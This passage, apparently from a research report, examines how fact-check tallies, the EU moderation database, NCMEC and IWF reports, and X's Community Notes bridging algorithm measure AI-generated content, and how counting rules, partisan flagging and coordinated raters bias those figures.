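Alternatively, suppose the organisations had no time for extra work and cut everything in proportion, keeping the total at 1,525. The AI share would again be 14.0%, but the number of AI-related articles would have fallen to about 214, so only the count would distinguish the two cases.

The calculation gives a rough limit on how much crowding out can explain. If June is the normal month instead, the AI share falls to 13.4%. An August share well below 13% would therefore need some other cause, such as fewer AI-generated fakes on other subjects or editors passing them over. A fall of one or two points could be chance, because even if each article were an independent random draw, the difference between two months of this size would have a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points.

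IDMO, EDMO's Italian branch, reported in *La crisi di Ceuta porta la disinformazione sull’immigrazione a un nuovo record* (2026) that 28 of 104 fact-checks in August (27%) were about immigration, up 20 percentage points in a month. IDMO said that attention to immigration had lowered the percentages for the other topics it monitors. In September, 17 of 131 fact-checks were about immigration, according to IDMO's *La crisi di Ceuta continua ad alimentare razzismo e intolleranza religiosa* (2026).

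Articles on everything else rose from 76 in August to 114 in September, but the number of contributing Italian outlets also rose, from three to four, so these totals overstate any crowding out. Per outlet, other articles rose only from 25 to 29, while immigration articles fell from nine to four. The total per outlet hardly changed (35 in August, 33 in September), as one would expect if staff time is the limit. This suggests that Ceuta displaced some other work, though the check is rough because outlets differ in size.

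A crisis does not always reduce the share of fact-checks that deal with AI-generated content. In March 2026, 665 of 1,690 articles (39%) were about the war between Israel, the US and Iran, according to EDMO's *Disinformation about the US–Israel war on Iran* (2026), leaving 1,025 on other topics. In April, when 34 organisations again replied and the total was nearly the same, 174 articles were about the war and 1,470 were on other topics. The war displaced far more work on other topics than Ceuta did, yet March had the highest AI share in the table.

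The effect depends on how much of the crisis material is itself AI-generated. If crisis articles make up a fraction c of the queue, then

AI share = c × a + (1 − c) × b

where a is the AI share among the crisis articles and b is the AI share among the rest. The crisis lowers the overall figure only if a is less than b. If articles on other subjects kept February's AI share of 16.8% in March, about 25% of the articles on the war must have been AI-related. Fake combat footage is an obvious use for a video generator. A rumour about a court ruling needs only text, which may be why Ceuta had the opposite effect.

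The size of c also matters, and Ceuta was unusually large for an immigration story. EDMO's *From Spain to Poland, disinformation on migrants overflows Europe in July* (2025) reported that immigration had reached 11% of 1,483 fact-checks in July 2025. That was the highest share since EDMO began monitoring the topic in October 2023, according to The Portugal News (2025), but it was half the share in August 2026. What fact-checkers check may have changed again since Ceuta, because EDMO's report of November 19, 2026 focused on false claims about protests in France, according to EDMO's announcement, *Monthly Report no. 5 is out* (2026).

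### One hoax, several articles

In November 2025 an AI-generated video showed a teacher in Ireland or the UK leading a classroom of children in Islamic prayer. EDMO links to articles about it from Spain, Italy and Ireland, so this one video accounted for at least three of that month's 205 AI-related articles.

Such repeat counting inflates the AI share only if organisations debunk AI-generated hoaxes more often than other hoaxes. Suppose ten out of 100 hoaxes are AI-generated. If each of those gets three articles on average and each of the others gets 1.5, the queue will contain 30 AI-related articles and 135 others. The AI share of articles is then 18%, although only 10% of the hoaxes are AI-generated. Repeat counting has the same effect here as a k of 2.

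There is some reason to expect such a difference, because pictures can spread between countries without translation, while a false claim about how to fill in a Dutch ballot paper will probably stay in the Netherlands. In October 2025, three of the four false stories that fact-checkers reported as most widespread in the EU involved AI-generated images or videos: the damage from Hurricane Melissa, the theft at the Louvre and the Ukrainian president in platform shoes. Yet AI-related articles were only 12% of the total. In November, just one of the top four was explicitly about AI-generated images, so October may have been unusual.

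Counting each claim once doesn't necessarily lower the AI share, though. ImageWhisperer's *Monthly Fact Check Intelligence Report* (2026) covers 943 claims that organisations around the world fact-checked in March 2026, and classes 313 (33%) as involving AI. EDMO's figure for that month was 20%. The two collections cover different regions and probably different kinds of outlet, which could easily outweigh any effect of repeat counting. To measure that effect, EDMO would have to group its articles by hoax and compare the AI share of hoaxes with the AI share of articles.

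### What the queue is meant to do

Fact-checkers could fairly object that they never set out to take a representative sample. In *Orbán’s Hungary Defeat Shows Disinformation is Not a Political Magic Trick*, Fülöp and Teczár (2026) describe the aim of work against disinformation as giving voters reliable information and ways to evaluate suspicious claims. If fact-checkers drew misleading posts at random, they would spend much of their time on posts that hardly anyone had seen. They show good judgement when they set aside a synthetic video of a heroic dog to deal with rumours about an open border, even if this lowers the share of their fact-checks that concern AI-generated content.

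This is a good defence of how fact-checkers choose what to check, but it doesn't make the AI share of their checks an estimate of the AI share of what circulates online. EDMO sometimes blurs the two. The heading in its January brief accurately refers to one "verified" false claim in five, but below it EDMO writes that the share of AI-generated disinformation "has steadily increased", which a reader could easily take to mean its share of all disinformation.

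The queue is better at showing that a type of fake exists and what it looks like than how common it is. Fact-checkers described the sexualised World Cup videos within weeks of the tournament's start, and their descriptions are useful whether the AI share in June was 15% or 10%. One could also read the AI share more narrowly, as the share of AI-generated fakes among the claims that editors consider most worth correcting. A policymaker might prefer this measure to a share of everything online, but it assumes that editors in 32 organisations judge harm in roughly the same way and don't pick claims just because they are quick to check.

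## What platform and hotline report counts measure

In 2025 the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) received 21.3 million reports of suspected child sexual exploitation. Members of the public sent about 170,000 of them, or 0.8%, according to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*, and companies sent the rest. Companies can search with software, unlike fact-checkers and note writers, who work through claims by hand. A change in that software can change a published total by hundreds of thousands.

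Report counts depend on enforcement effort and the rules as well as on the amount of harmful content, so they can rise while prevalence falls. Suppose users of a platform post 10 million items in a year, 100,000 of which break the rules. The platform finds and removes 20% of those, so it reports 20,000 removals. The next year users again post 10 million items, but only 80,000 break the rules, and better software finds half of them. Removals double to 40,000, while prevalence falls from 1% of posts to 0.8%. The number of rule-breaking posts that stay up also falls, from 80,000 to 40,000.

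Now suppose the platform bans unlabelled AI-generated videos, which make up 20,000 of the posts it used to allow. If the software finds half of these too, removals rise to 50,000 and prevalence goes back up to 1%, although nobody has changed what they post.

Reports also rose in the United States after a 2024 law, the REPORT Act, required companies to report child sex trafficking and online enticement as well as abuse images. In 2025, trafficking reports to NCMEC rose 323% and enticement reports rose 158%. NCMEC considers the new trafficking figures more realistic, which means the old ones were too low. The increase therefore includes crimes that companies would not have reported before.

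### The EU's database of moderation decisions

When a platform removes or restricts a user's content in the EU, the Digital Services Act requires it to give the user a "statement of reasons". Platforms also send these statements to the European Commission's public database. *Record Sufficiency* (2026) lists 35 attributes in the statement format, and every published statement includes the platform's name and whether the platform automated the decision. Other fields cover the type of restriction, the kind of violation, and whether the platform acted on its own initiative or after a notice from someone else.

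One field gives the type of content and includes "synthetic media" as an option, so researchers can single out AI-generated content if platforms use that option. *When Is Content "AI-Generated Enough"?* (Sekwenz, 2026) reports 153 million statements marked "synthetic media" from September 2023 to April 2026. Facebook accounted for 118.3 million, Instagram for 31.4 million, X for 2.7 million and Threads for 0.7 million.

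Those four platforms account for nearly all of the total, so TikTok's share is close to zero. Yet TikTok sent more statements than any other large social platform in 2024, and 24% of the TikTok misinformation in Science Feedback's sample was AI-generated. TikTok almost certainly restricts many synthetic videos but files them under another content type, such as ordinary video.

X, by contrast, may file most of what it restricts as synthetic media. *When Transparency Falls Short* (Tessa, Shahi and colleagues, 2026) reports that X sent about 628,000 statements of all kinds from March to October 2024, or roughly 80,000 a month. Its synthetic-media statements alone average about 88,000 a month over the period that Sekwenz covers. Otherwise, X's moderation must have grown a lot after 2024.

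The heading also doesn't show why a platform made a decision. On one day in June 2024, X reported a surge of restrictions on synthetic content, imposed mainly because the content was pornographic or outside the scope of its service. A platform that removes an AI-generated nude image under its nudity rules might also have removed a nude photograph. As Sekwenz points out, the figures count statements rather than unique items, and they do not measure prevalence.

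Platforms attributed 98% of the synthetic-media statements to their own initiative, so the count mainly reflects what platforms chose to look for rather than what users flagged. Outsiders also cannot retrieve the posts and judge them again, because the database must exclude personal data.

### Missing and implausible fields

Tessa and colleagues examined 1.58 billion statements from the eight largest social media platforms in the EU, covering the eight months around the European Parliament elections of June 2024. All eight platforms filled in the required fields. TikTok, Instagram, Facebook and LinkedIn never used any of the optional ones, and the other four used only a few, in a small fraction of statements.

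Platforms must choose a category of violation, but the category isn't always informative. One option, "scope of platform service", can cover anything from nudity to restrictions on age or language. On average, platforms chose it for 42.7% of statements in the database's first 100 days and 41.0% in the last 100 days of the study. YouTube and Snapchat used it much less in the later period, while Facebook, Instagram, LinkedIn and X used it more. A drop in a specific category could therefore mean that platforms had started to file the same violations under this vague one.

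Some of the vague reporting may result from the format itself. *Towards More Granular Reasoning* (2026) compared the database's categories with platforms' terms and conditions and found that the catch-all option overlaps with more specific ones, so platforms may often have several plausible categories for the same rule. The comparison can't show how much of the vague reporting comes from this overlap and how much from platforms' unwillingness to be specific.

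Some entries have impossible dates. On May 10, 2024, TikTok submitted more than 12,000 statements in which the moderation date came before the publication date. These were only about 0.1% of TikTok's statements that day, but they could make up a much larger share of a filtered dataset.

X's entries are more doubtful. It reported no delay between publication and moderation, yet described 99% of its recent decisions as fully manual. For both to be true, human moderators would have to spot deepfakes almost as soon as they appeared. *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation* (2025) also notes that X's own transparency reports mention some automation. Of the four platforms that account for most synthetic-media statements, X therefore has the least reliable data on how it finds such content.

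Tessa and colleagues looked for changes in platforms' moderation around the elections and found no meaningful ones, although the platforms had claimed in their risk reports to have taken special measures. The platforms may have done less than they claimed or taken measures that produce no statements, or the broad categories may have hidden the change. The clearest sign of election-related moderation was a batch of comments that LinkedIn restricted in September 2024, which was visible only because LinkedIn had used the specific category for harm to elections.

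### AI-related reports to NCMEC

NCMEC runs the CyberTipline, the US reporting system for child sexual exploitation. US law requires companies to report child sexual abuse material they become aware of, so a company that searches more will usually report more. NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* lists 4,700 reports connected with generative AI for 2023, 67,000 for 2024 and 1.5 million for 2025.

The 2025 total is about 22 times that of 2024, but Amazon alone sent 1.1 million of the reports. Amazon was checking public web data for CSAM before using it to train its AI models. Its software compared files with a database of known abuse images, which show real victims. Amazon told Bloomberg that none of its reports concerned AI-generated material.

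Most of Amazon's reports for 2025 did not concern child sexual abuse material. In a letter to the chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee, Amazon (2026) stated that it had reported 1,098,047 possible cases that year. After human review, it confirmed 4,376 and retracted the other 1,093,671, or 99.6%. NCMEC's report on 2025 includes Amazon's 1.1 million in the AI-related total, but it describes what they were and gives a separate figure without them.

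Amazon had deliberately set a loose matching threshold to avoid missing anything. According to its transparency report for 2025, the company scanned billions of items. If that means at least two billion, the software wrongly flagged at most about one harmless item in 1,800. False alarms still outnumbered confirmed cases by 250 to 1, because known CSAM was so rare in the data. Human review, which would normally remove false alarms, came only after the reports had entered NCMEC's count.

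Pfefferkorn's *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* explains that these reports looked like reports of AI-generated images because the CyberTipline form had a single box labelled "Generative AI". According to NCMEC's technical documentation, the box was only for files that the reporting company believed to be AI-generated, but companies also ticked it for old abuse images in training data, text prompts asking for abuse images, and attempts to upload such images to an AI tool.

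In July 2025 *The New York Times* reported that NCMEC had received 485,000 AI-related reports in the first six months of the year, under a headline about AI-generated images flooding the internet. Amazon had sent 380,000 of the reports, or 78%. The newspaper soon added a correction saying that the total included attempts to create material, but Techdirt's *Six Months Of ‘AI CSAM Crisis’ Headlines Were Based On Misleading Data* points out that this still didn't cover what Amazon had been doing. The misunderstanding lasted until January 2026, when Bloomberg reporters looked into the reports and the explanation came out. The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material* (2026) attributes "the vast majority" of the AI-related reports in 2025 to Amazon.

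Pfefferkorn blames both organisations, because NCMEC knew that companies used the box in different ways and Amazon could have explained its reports in a few sentences. NCMEC replied that Amazon had sent neither the files nor their digital fingerprints, and that it had learned of the false positives only a week earlier.

### What remains without Amazon

NCMEC's breakdown of the other reports gives several possible answers to how many concern AI-generated abuse material:

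| AI-related reports in 2025 | Number |
|---|---|
| Amazon's scan of training data | 1.1 million |
| Users who used AI to engage with or alter an abuse file, with no text prompt in the report | more than 145,000 |
| AI's role unclear | more than 133,000 |
| Users who uploaded a file and wrote prompts to try to generate abuse material | more than 30,000 |
| Abuse material that other companies found in training data | more than 12,000 |
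| Users who generated or possessed AI-generated abuse material | more than 7,000 |
| Other uses, such as chat-based exploitation | more than 3,000 |

Only the 7,000 reports clearly describe people who had made or kept AI-generated abuse material. NCMEC's 2025 report gives a figure of more than 182,000 for offenders "possessing, generating or attempting to generate" it, which matches the sum of the 7,000, the 30,000 and the 145,000. The count for the same year can be 7,000, 182,000 or 1.5 million, depending on the definition.

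Pfefferkorn concluded in January 2026 that there had never been a massive increase in AI-generated CSAM, but the full-year data for 2025 make this conclusion look too strong. The head of the CyberTipline had told Bloomberg that AI-related reports from companies other than Amazon came in "really, really small volumes". Yet even without Amazon, there were roughly 400,000 AI-related reports in 2025, which is not a small volume. About 105,000 of these came in the first half of the year, so the second half had nearly three times as many. Many of the reports may not involve a finished AI-generated image, and a new scanning system at one or two companies could explain much of the rise.

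Growth outside Amazon may have been larger than the sixfold increase from 67,000 AI-related reports in 2024 to 400,000 in 2025, because only the 2025 figure excludes Amazon. Amazon's AI division filed 30,759 reports in 2024. If it marked all of them as AI-related, other companies and the public sent about 36,000 AI-related reports that year, and the increase was elevenfold.

The checkbox also misses a lot of AI-generated material. From 2023 to 2025, NCMEC's staff classed more than 158,000 images and videos as AI-generated, while the companies that submitted reports marked just over 11,000. Companies have been able to mark files since October 2023. Counting only the files that companies marked therefore greatly understates the number of AI-generated images, even though the total of AI-related reports greatly overstates it.

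The staff's count is the better guide to how much synthetic material NCMEC receives, but it is probably too low as well, because staff don't view every file. Companies submitted 55.7 million images and videos in 2025. Even if all 158,000 AI-generated files had arrived that year, they would have made up about 0.3% of the total. This is a share of all files submitted, including repeats. Fewer than half of the images and about a quarter of the videos were unique.

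### The origin of an 8,400% increase

The 2026 index from Childlight, a child safety research institute, says AI-related reports to NCMEC have grown by more than 8,400% since 2023. According to EconoTimes' *U.S. CyberTipline Logged More Than 400,000 AI-Linked Reports in 2025* (2026), Childlight compared 4,700 reports in 2023 with more than 400,000 in 2025. The arithmetic is correct, but the 2025 count seems to leave out Amazon's reports, since subtracting Amazon's 1.1 million from the total of 1.5 million leaves 400,000.

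The 2023 starting figure is the bigger problem. NCMEC began tracking AI-related reports only in January 2023, and for most of that year companies had no box for marking a file as AI-generated. They may have sent many relevant reports that were not counted as AI-related. Such an undercount would greatly inflate the percentage increase even if the latest figure is correct. If the real number in 2023 had been 20,000, for example, the increase would have been 1,900%.

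The 2025 figure is uncertain too. Childlight says NCMEC couldn't determine AI's role in more than 200,000 reports, while NCMEC's page says more than 133,000. With the higher number, the categories in the table, excluding Amazon, would total about 400,000 reports, and AI's role would be unclear in half of the reports behind the 8,400% figure.

Childlight itself warns that reporting practices can create an apparent surge, and it recommends separate categories for fully synthetic images and altered pictures of real children. The data are evidence of a large rise in reports that companies or the public connected with AI, but not of an 84-fold rise in AI-generated abuse images.

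### Counts by the Internet Watch Foundation

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British hotline, counts material as criminal only after its analysts have assessed it. In 2025 they identified 8,029 realistic AI-generated images and videos of child sexual abuse, 14% more than in 2024, according to IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026). This is far below NCMEC's 1.5 million, but an analyst judged each item to be both criminal and AI-generated.

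Human review removes most of the ambiguity about what counts as a case, but the measured growth rate still depends on the unit counted. According to The Independent's *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (2026), the number of reports containing such material rose from 193 to 491. The 2024 figures marked "about" below are calculated from the 14% increase.

| What the IWF counted | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
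|---|---|---|---|
| Reports with AI-generated abuse material | 193 | 491 | +154% |
| AI-generated images and videos together | about 7,000 | 8,029 | +14% |
| AI-generated videos | 13 | 3,443 | 265-fold |
| AI-generated still images | about 7,000 | 4,586 | about −35% |

The number of still images fell by about a third in the year for which the IWF announced a record. An enormous rise in videos, consistent with improvements in video generators, more than offset the fall. If all the items came from the reports in the table, the average report contained about 36 items in 2024 and 16 in 2025. One creator may produce many images of the same child, so finding or missing a single collection can noticeably change a year's total.

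The 2025 fall in still images did not last. Pandey (2026), in *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%*, reports that the IWF assessed 6,310 AI-generated images as criminal in the first half of 2026, more than in all of 2025.

The AI-generated share also depends on whether images, videos or reports are counted. It was 1% of the 449,298 abuse images that the IWF recorded in 2025, according to IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery*, but 5.4% of the 63,682 criminal videos in IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Videos*. It was about 0.2% of the 311,610 reports that the IWF confirmed in 2025.

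Analysts still find only part of what exists. According to CEOP Education's *IWF Annual Report 2025*, the IWF gets reports from the public, industry and police, and also searches for material itself. More staff or better search tools could therefore raise its totals, just as new software raised the removals in the example above.

AI-generated images are also getting harder to recognise. According to IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (2026), analysts often recognise material as synthetic only because they know the victims it depicts. They may therefore count a realistic synthetic image of an unfamiliar child as a photograph. The image is still included in the IWF's overall total, but it lowers the reported AI share. Unless analysts' methods keep up, the IWF's figures will undercount AI-generated material by more as image generators improve.

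### Complaints from the people depicted

A person shown in a fake nude picture is better placed than any analyst to recognise it as fake, because they know they never posed for it. In the UK, people under 18 can report sexual images of themselves through Report Remove, a service run by the IWF and the helpline Childline. It received 420 reports involving images that children believed to be fake in the first half of 2026, compared with 397 in all of 2025, according to CADE's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK*.

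These reports don't establish that AI was involved. A child can know that an image is fake without knowing whether someone made it with a "nudify" app or ordinary editing software. The service also received 1,894 submissions in 2025, 66% more than the year before. About a fifth of those involved suspected fakes. If the total kept growing at a similar rate in 2026, the number of suspected fakes would have risen even without an increase in their share.

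A reporting service's figures leave out victims who don't know about the service or don't know that a fake image of them exists. They also leave out many who are too ashamed to report. Complaint counts are therefore better evidence that fake images are affecting particular children than of how many children are affected.

NCMEC runs a similar service, Take It Down, for people whose explicit images date from before they turned 18. In 2025 it received more than 130,000 requests about more than 273,000 images and videos. The service accepts both real and AI-generated images, and NCMEC's total doesn't separate them.

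Since May 2026, the US Take It Down Act has required platforms to remove intimate images published without consent when the person depicted asks. The duty covers photographs as well as deepfakes, so a platform's total of removal requests would be a poor measure of deepfakes unless the platform recorded the two separately. Even then, requests could rise because more people had learned of their right to make them.

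## Partisan flagging and the demand for cross-party agreement

People who flag political posts often can't be sure that the content is false, unlike people who report fake nudes of themselves, and many dislike the side that posted it. They tend to flag the other side's posts more than their own, so if most flaggers lean one way, the other side's posts will be over-represented in the count. Groups can also agree to flag certain posts or to protect others from flags.

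Partisan flagging does not necessarily bias an estimate of the AI share, meaning the share of misleading items that are AI-generated. Suppose the left and the right each post 1,000 misleading items, and 100 of each side's items are AI-generated. If users flag the right's items three times as often as the left's, the AI share of flagged items is still 10%. But if 150 of the right's items and 50 of the left's are AI-generated, the same flagging gives an AI share of 12.5%, although the true share is still 10%. If users flag the left's items three times as often instead, the AI share of flagged items is 7.5%.

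More generally, let s be the right's share of all misleading items and w its share of flagged items. Let a be the AI share of the right's misleading items and b the AI share of the left's. If users flag each side's AI-generated items as readily as that side's other items, then

bias in the AI share = (w − s) × (a − b)

The bias is zero if flaggers treat the two sides alike or if AI-generated content is evenly spread between them. The flagged share stays between a and b, however lopsided the flagging is. *The Synthetic Media Shift* doesn't sort posts by party, so we can't get a and b from its AI shares, and any gap between them has to be assumed.

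### Partisan motives and accurate flags

Partisan flaggers can still be careful. In late 2022, Martel, Allen and colleagues, in *Harnessing Partisan Motives to Combat Misinformation*, showed 2,380 Americans 80 headlines each. Twenty were about entertainment. The other 60 were news headlines, balanced between true and false and between those favouring Democrats and those favouring Republicans. Participants could flag any headline they thought false or misleading, but had to explain why in writing.

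The researchers scored participants' political motivation by their dislike of the other party, the strength of their views and their political knowledge. The more motivated half wrote 10,259 flags, and the other half wrote 5,305. The more motivated half targeted the other party more but was also more accurate, with 77% of its flags on false headlines, compared with 62% for the other half.

The same researchers then looked at notes from the first months of the Community Notes pilot in 2021. Users with more extreme politics wrote more notes, but their notes were not clearly more or less accurate than other users' notes. Professional fact-checkers judged 461 of the posts and agreed with 79% of the notes on them. Where the researchers could infer the note writer's politics, 67% of notes were on false posts from the other side and 12% on false posts from the writer's own side.

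So flags can be accurate and still be a skewed sample of false content. The pilot's users wrote nearly six notes on the other side's false posts for every one on their own side's. In the survey, where everyone saw the same balanced set of headlines, participants' odds of flagging a false one were only about 21% lower if it favoured their own party. The pilot's volunteers may have been more partisan than the survey's participants, but the difference suggests that much of the imbalance on X comes from which posts people choose to examine.

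Partisanship can also affect how good a note is. Juncosa, Mohammadi and colleagues (2026), in *The Benefit of Collective Intelligence in Community-Based Content Moderation*, asked 432 Democrats and Republicans to write a note on a political post alone, then revise it with a partner over chat. Experts found the joint notes more helpful than the individual ones, but the gain shrank when partners could see each other's party. In some teams the joint note was slightly worse. Part of the overall gain may come from having a second attempt, but that can't explain why the gain was smaller when party was visible, since participants had a second attempt either way.

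Contributors on X use aliases, which puts them closer to the condition where party affiliation was hidden. If a platform started showing note writers' politics, it might get weaker notes and display fewer of them, even if what people posted stayed the same.

### How the bridging algorithm works

In the early pilot of Community Notes, then called Birdwatch, a note needed 84% of its ratings to be "helpful", so a large enough group of raters from one side could get a note approved. *Birdwatch* (Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues, 2022) describes the replacement, a bridging algorithm that looks for agreement between raters who usually disagree.

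The algorithm first turns ratings into numbers: 1 for "helpful", 0.5 for "somewhat helpful" and 0 for "not helpful". It then models the rating that user u gives to note n as

predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

Here μ is the general tendency to rate notes as helpful, and i_u is how lenient the rater is. The rater's leaning is f_u and the note's is f_n. Their product is positive when both lean the same way and negative when they lean opposite ways. The remaining term, i_n, is how helpful raters find the note beyond what leniency and leanings explain, and it is the only term that counts towards whether the note is displayed.

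The algorithm receives no data on which party a rater supports. It estimates all the terms from the ratings by minimising the squared prediction errors plus a penalty for large values. The penalty is five times as heavy on i_n as on the leanings (0.15 against 0.03), so the algorithm attributes as much of the ratings as possible to leanings.

Suppose that raters with a leaning of 1 give a note ratings 0.6 higher than μ and their leniency predict. If only these raters have rated it, the values that fit with the smallest penalty are i_n = 0.1 and f_n = 0.5, since 0.1 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.6. Now suppose that equally many raters with a leaning of −1 like the note just as much. A non-zero f_n would raise the prediction for one group and lower it for the other, so i_n has to account for the full 0.6. (Real estimates are somewhat lower, because the penalty also shrinks them.)

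In the 2022 version, the algorithm rated a note "helpful" if i_n was at least 0.40 and "not helpful" if it was −0.08 or below. Only the note that both groups liked would appear on the post. The algorithm ignored raters with fewer than ten ratings. After a first run, it dropped raters who had agreed with the provisional verdicts less than 66% of the time, then ran again.

The leanings are political. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Algorithmic resolution of crowd-sourced moderation on X in polarized settings across countries*, fitted the model to 133 million ratings. They found that 95.0% of the notes on posts by Republican members of Congress had a leaning of one sign, and 94.6% of the notes on posts by Democratic members had a leaning of the opposite sign.

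X still scored notes with this kind of model in May 2026, according to *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026). But X has tightened its thresholds and, since late 2025, has used a second model that can publish notes with fewer ratings, as *Needs More Ratings* describes. The share of notes that pass can therefore change even if what people post and flag stays the same.

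### Why Republicans' posts get more helpful notes

Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2025), in *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation*, analyzed English-language notes from January 2023 to June 2024 that labeled a post misleading. They used two methods to infer each poster's party from the accounts the poster followed. When the methods disagreed or one gave no result, they used a language model to infer the party from the poster's posts. This left 218,382 notes on posts by 39,140 users.

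| | Posts by Republicans | Posts by Democrats |
|---|---|---|
| Share of proposed notes | 60% | 40% |
| Proposed notes rated helpful | 10.4% | 6.8% |
| Number of helpful notes | 13,658 | 5,911 |
| Share of helpful notes | 70% | 30% |

Republicans' posts received 2.3 times as many helpful notes as Democrats' posts. The ratio falls to 1.7 or 2.1 if the researchers use only one of the two methods for inferring party.

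Republicans' posts may attract more notes simply because Republicans post more. To check this, Renault and colleagues drew a random sample of 474,394 English posts containing the word "the", dated from 2014 to 2024. The proportion from Republicans had risen considerably since Elon Musk bought the platform, but Democrats still posted more. This rules out the number of posts as the explanation, but Republicans' posts could still have reached more people, which would attract more notes even if the posts were no more misleading.

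Renault and colleagues conclude that Republicans share more misleading content. Another possible explanation is that Democrats may be over-represented among the people who write and rate notes, which would lead to more notes targeting Republicans. They reply that the bridging algorithm should then reduce the imbalance, since notes supported by only one side are not rated helpful. Instead, the share of notes targeting Republicans rises from 60% of proposed notes to 70% of those rated helpful.

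This is a strong argument, but it depends on how well the algorithm estimates raters' leanings. In the example above, if the algorithm had given the one-sided raters a leaning of 0.3 instead of 1, i_n would have been 0.41, and the note would have appeared without any support from the other side.

Ordinary users also seem to flag differently from contributors. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that right-leaning Americans wrote 42% of the posts on which users had requested a note, 58% of those with a proposed note and 69% of those with a note rated helpful. Requests began in July 2024, so the three percentages cover different periods. But Chuai and colleagues found a similar pattern within a single set of requested posts, where Republicans' posts were more likely than Democrats' to get a note. Contributors may be better than requesters at identifying misleading posts, or the two groups may have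 opposite political leanings.

Deletions could also explain part of the gap. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti could retrieve only posts that were still online, and they point out that left-leaning users may be quicker to delete a post once a helpful note appears. Among the retrieved posts with proposed notes, 12.9% of those by right-leaning users had a helpful note, compared with 8.3% of those by left-leaning users. For deletions to explain the whole difference, left-leaning users would have to delete about 39% of their posts with helpful notes while right-leaning users deleted none. Some difference in deletion is plausible, but one that large seems unlikely.

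The evidence favours a real difference in what the two sides share, though 2.3 may not be its true size. To separate the explanations, researchers could draw posts at random soon after publication and have a politically balanced panel judge them without seeing the author. If the panel found the same imbalance as in the notes, biased flagging would not explain it. Researchers could also rerun X's algorithm with equal numbers of raters from each side.

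The dispute may not matter much for the AI share. Suppose the two sides post equal amounts of misleading content, so that the rise from 50% to 70% is entirely due to biased flagging. If the AI share were ten percentage points higher on the right than on the left, biased flagging would shift the measured AI share by 0.20 × 10, or two percentage points.

### A preference for uncontested posts

Bridging limits the power of a one-sided crowd, but it also favours notes on posts that nobody wants to defend. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that, in the US, 39.0% of notes about scams, fraud and impersonation reached "helpful" status, compared with 6.0% of notes about presidential candidates and parties and 5.5% of those about the Israeli-Palestinian conflict. A correct note on these political topics can fail because one side's raters don't accept it or don't rate it.

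In June 2026, Agents of Influence's *Why X's Community Notes is struggling* examined 60 notes on 29 posts that made the same claim about election results. Fifty-one of the notes debunked it, citing sources such as the county's official results page. None of the 60 reached the "helpful" status needed for display, although the posts had about 25 million views in total. A count of displayed notes would therefore put the claim's prevalence at zero.

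AI-generated posts can fall into either group. Suppose contributors write 500 notes on AI-generated scams and 500 on AI-generated pictures of candidates, and the notes pass at the rates above. X would display 195 notes on the scams and 30 on the pictures. Notes on the pictures would make up half of the proposed notes but only 13% of the displayed ones, so a researcher who used displayed notes might conclude that political deepfakes were rare.

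Overall, though, raters in CONVEX reached a verdict more often on posts with AI-generated videos (36.2%) than on posts with other misleading videos (about 30%). The differences for images were small (30.5% for AI-generated, 28.4% for miscaptioned and 30.4% for edited).

*The Synthetic Media Shift* suggests that AI-generated media contain visible errors that raters can agree on, and that links to detection tools help settle whether the media are AI-generated. AI-generated posts also tend to attract likes, while miscaptioned ones attract more replies and reposts, which fits the idea that people argue less about AI-generated posts. Their advantage in getting raters to agree could shrink as the visible errors disappear.

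The difference in how often notes reach consensus is enough to change the share that concern AI-generated videos. Suppose 1,000 notes are proposed about videos and 128 (12.8%) concern AI-generated ones. If 36.2% of these and 30% of the other 872 get a verdict, 46 notes on AI-generated videos and 262 others remain, which raises the AI share to about 15%.

These verdicts include "not helpful", which keeps a note off the post. CONVEX's shares of helpful notes, 81% for AI-generated videos and 71% for the others, must refer to notes with a verdict, because X displays only about a tenth of all notes. Applying these shares leaves 38 notes on AI-generated videos and 186 on the others, which raises the AI share to 17%. This is only an illustration, because it applies consensus rates for posts to a share of notes. Still, the filter could move the AI share by more than the two points in the partisan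 example, even if AI-generated content were spread evenly between the parties.

The measure also depends on who writes the notes. R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* found that 18.0% of notes by AI accounts were rated helpful between September 2025 and March 2026, compared with 8.9% of notes by humans. The 24 active AI accounts wrote 7.4% of all notes, which implies that they wrote about 14% of the displayed ones. If their operators set them to look for synthetic images, the share of displayed notes about such images could rise quickly.

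### Hyperactive raters and coordinated flagging

A minority of very active raters supply many of the ratings behind these verdicts. Nudo, Nemmi and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes*, analysed 184 million ratings by 1.3 million raters and found that 20% of the raters gave about 80% of the ratings. On notes about partisan accounts, the most active tenth of raters were the most polarised and mainly favoured Republicans.

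That measure of leaning treats a "helpful" rating on a note that corrects a Republican as a sign of Democratic leaning, so if Republicans do post more misleading content, an impartial rater who supports every correct note will look like a Democrat. The results are better evidence that active raters consistently support the same side than of how many of them belong to each side.

Nudo and colleagues also reran X's algorithm without the most active raters. When they removed just ten people, 4,587 of the 152,565 helpful notes (3.0%) lost that status. The effect on the AI share, meaning the share of helpful notes that concern AI-generated posts, depends on which notes are lost. Suppose the AI share starts at 7.3%, the figure that Drolsbach and colleagues found among posts with displayed notes. It would rise to 7.5% if none of the lost notes concerned AI-generated posts, and fall to 4.4% if all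 of them did.

The ten raters may have acted independently. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025) simulated raters who coordinated to mark down helpful notes from a targeted group. When these raters made up about 20% of the total, the algorithm published none of the targeted notes, while other notes were unaffected. *Needs More Ratings* mentions that coordinated accounts can also feign agreement across parties to get a note displayed.

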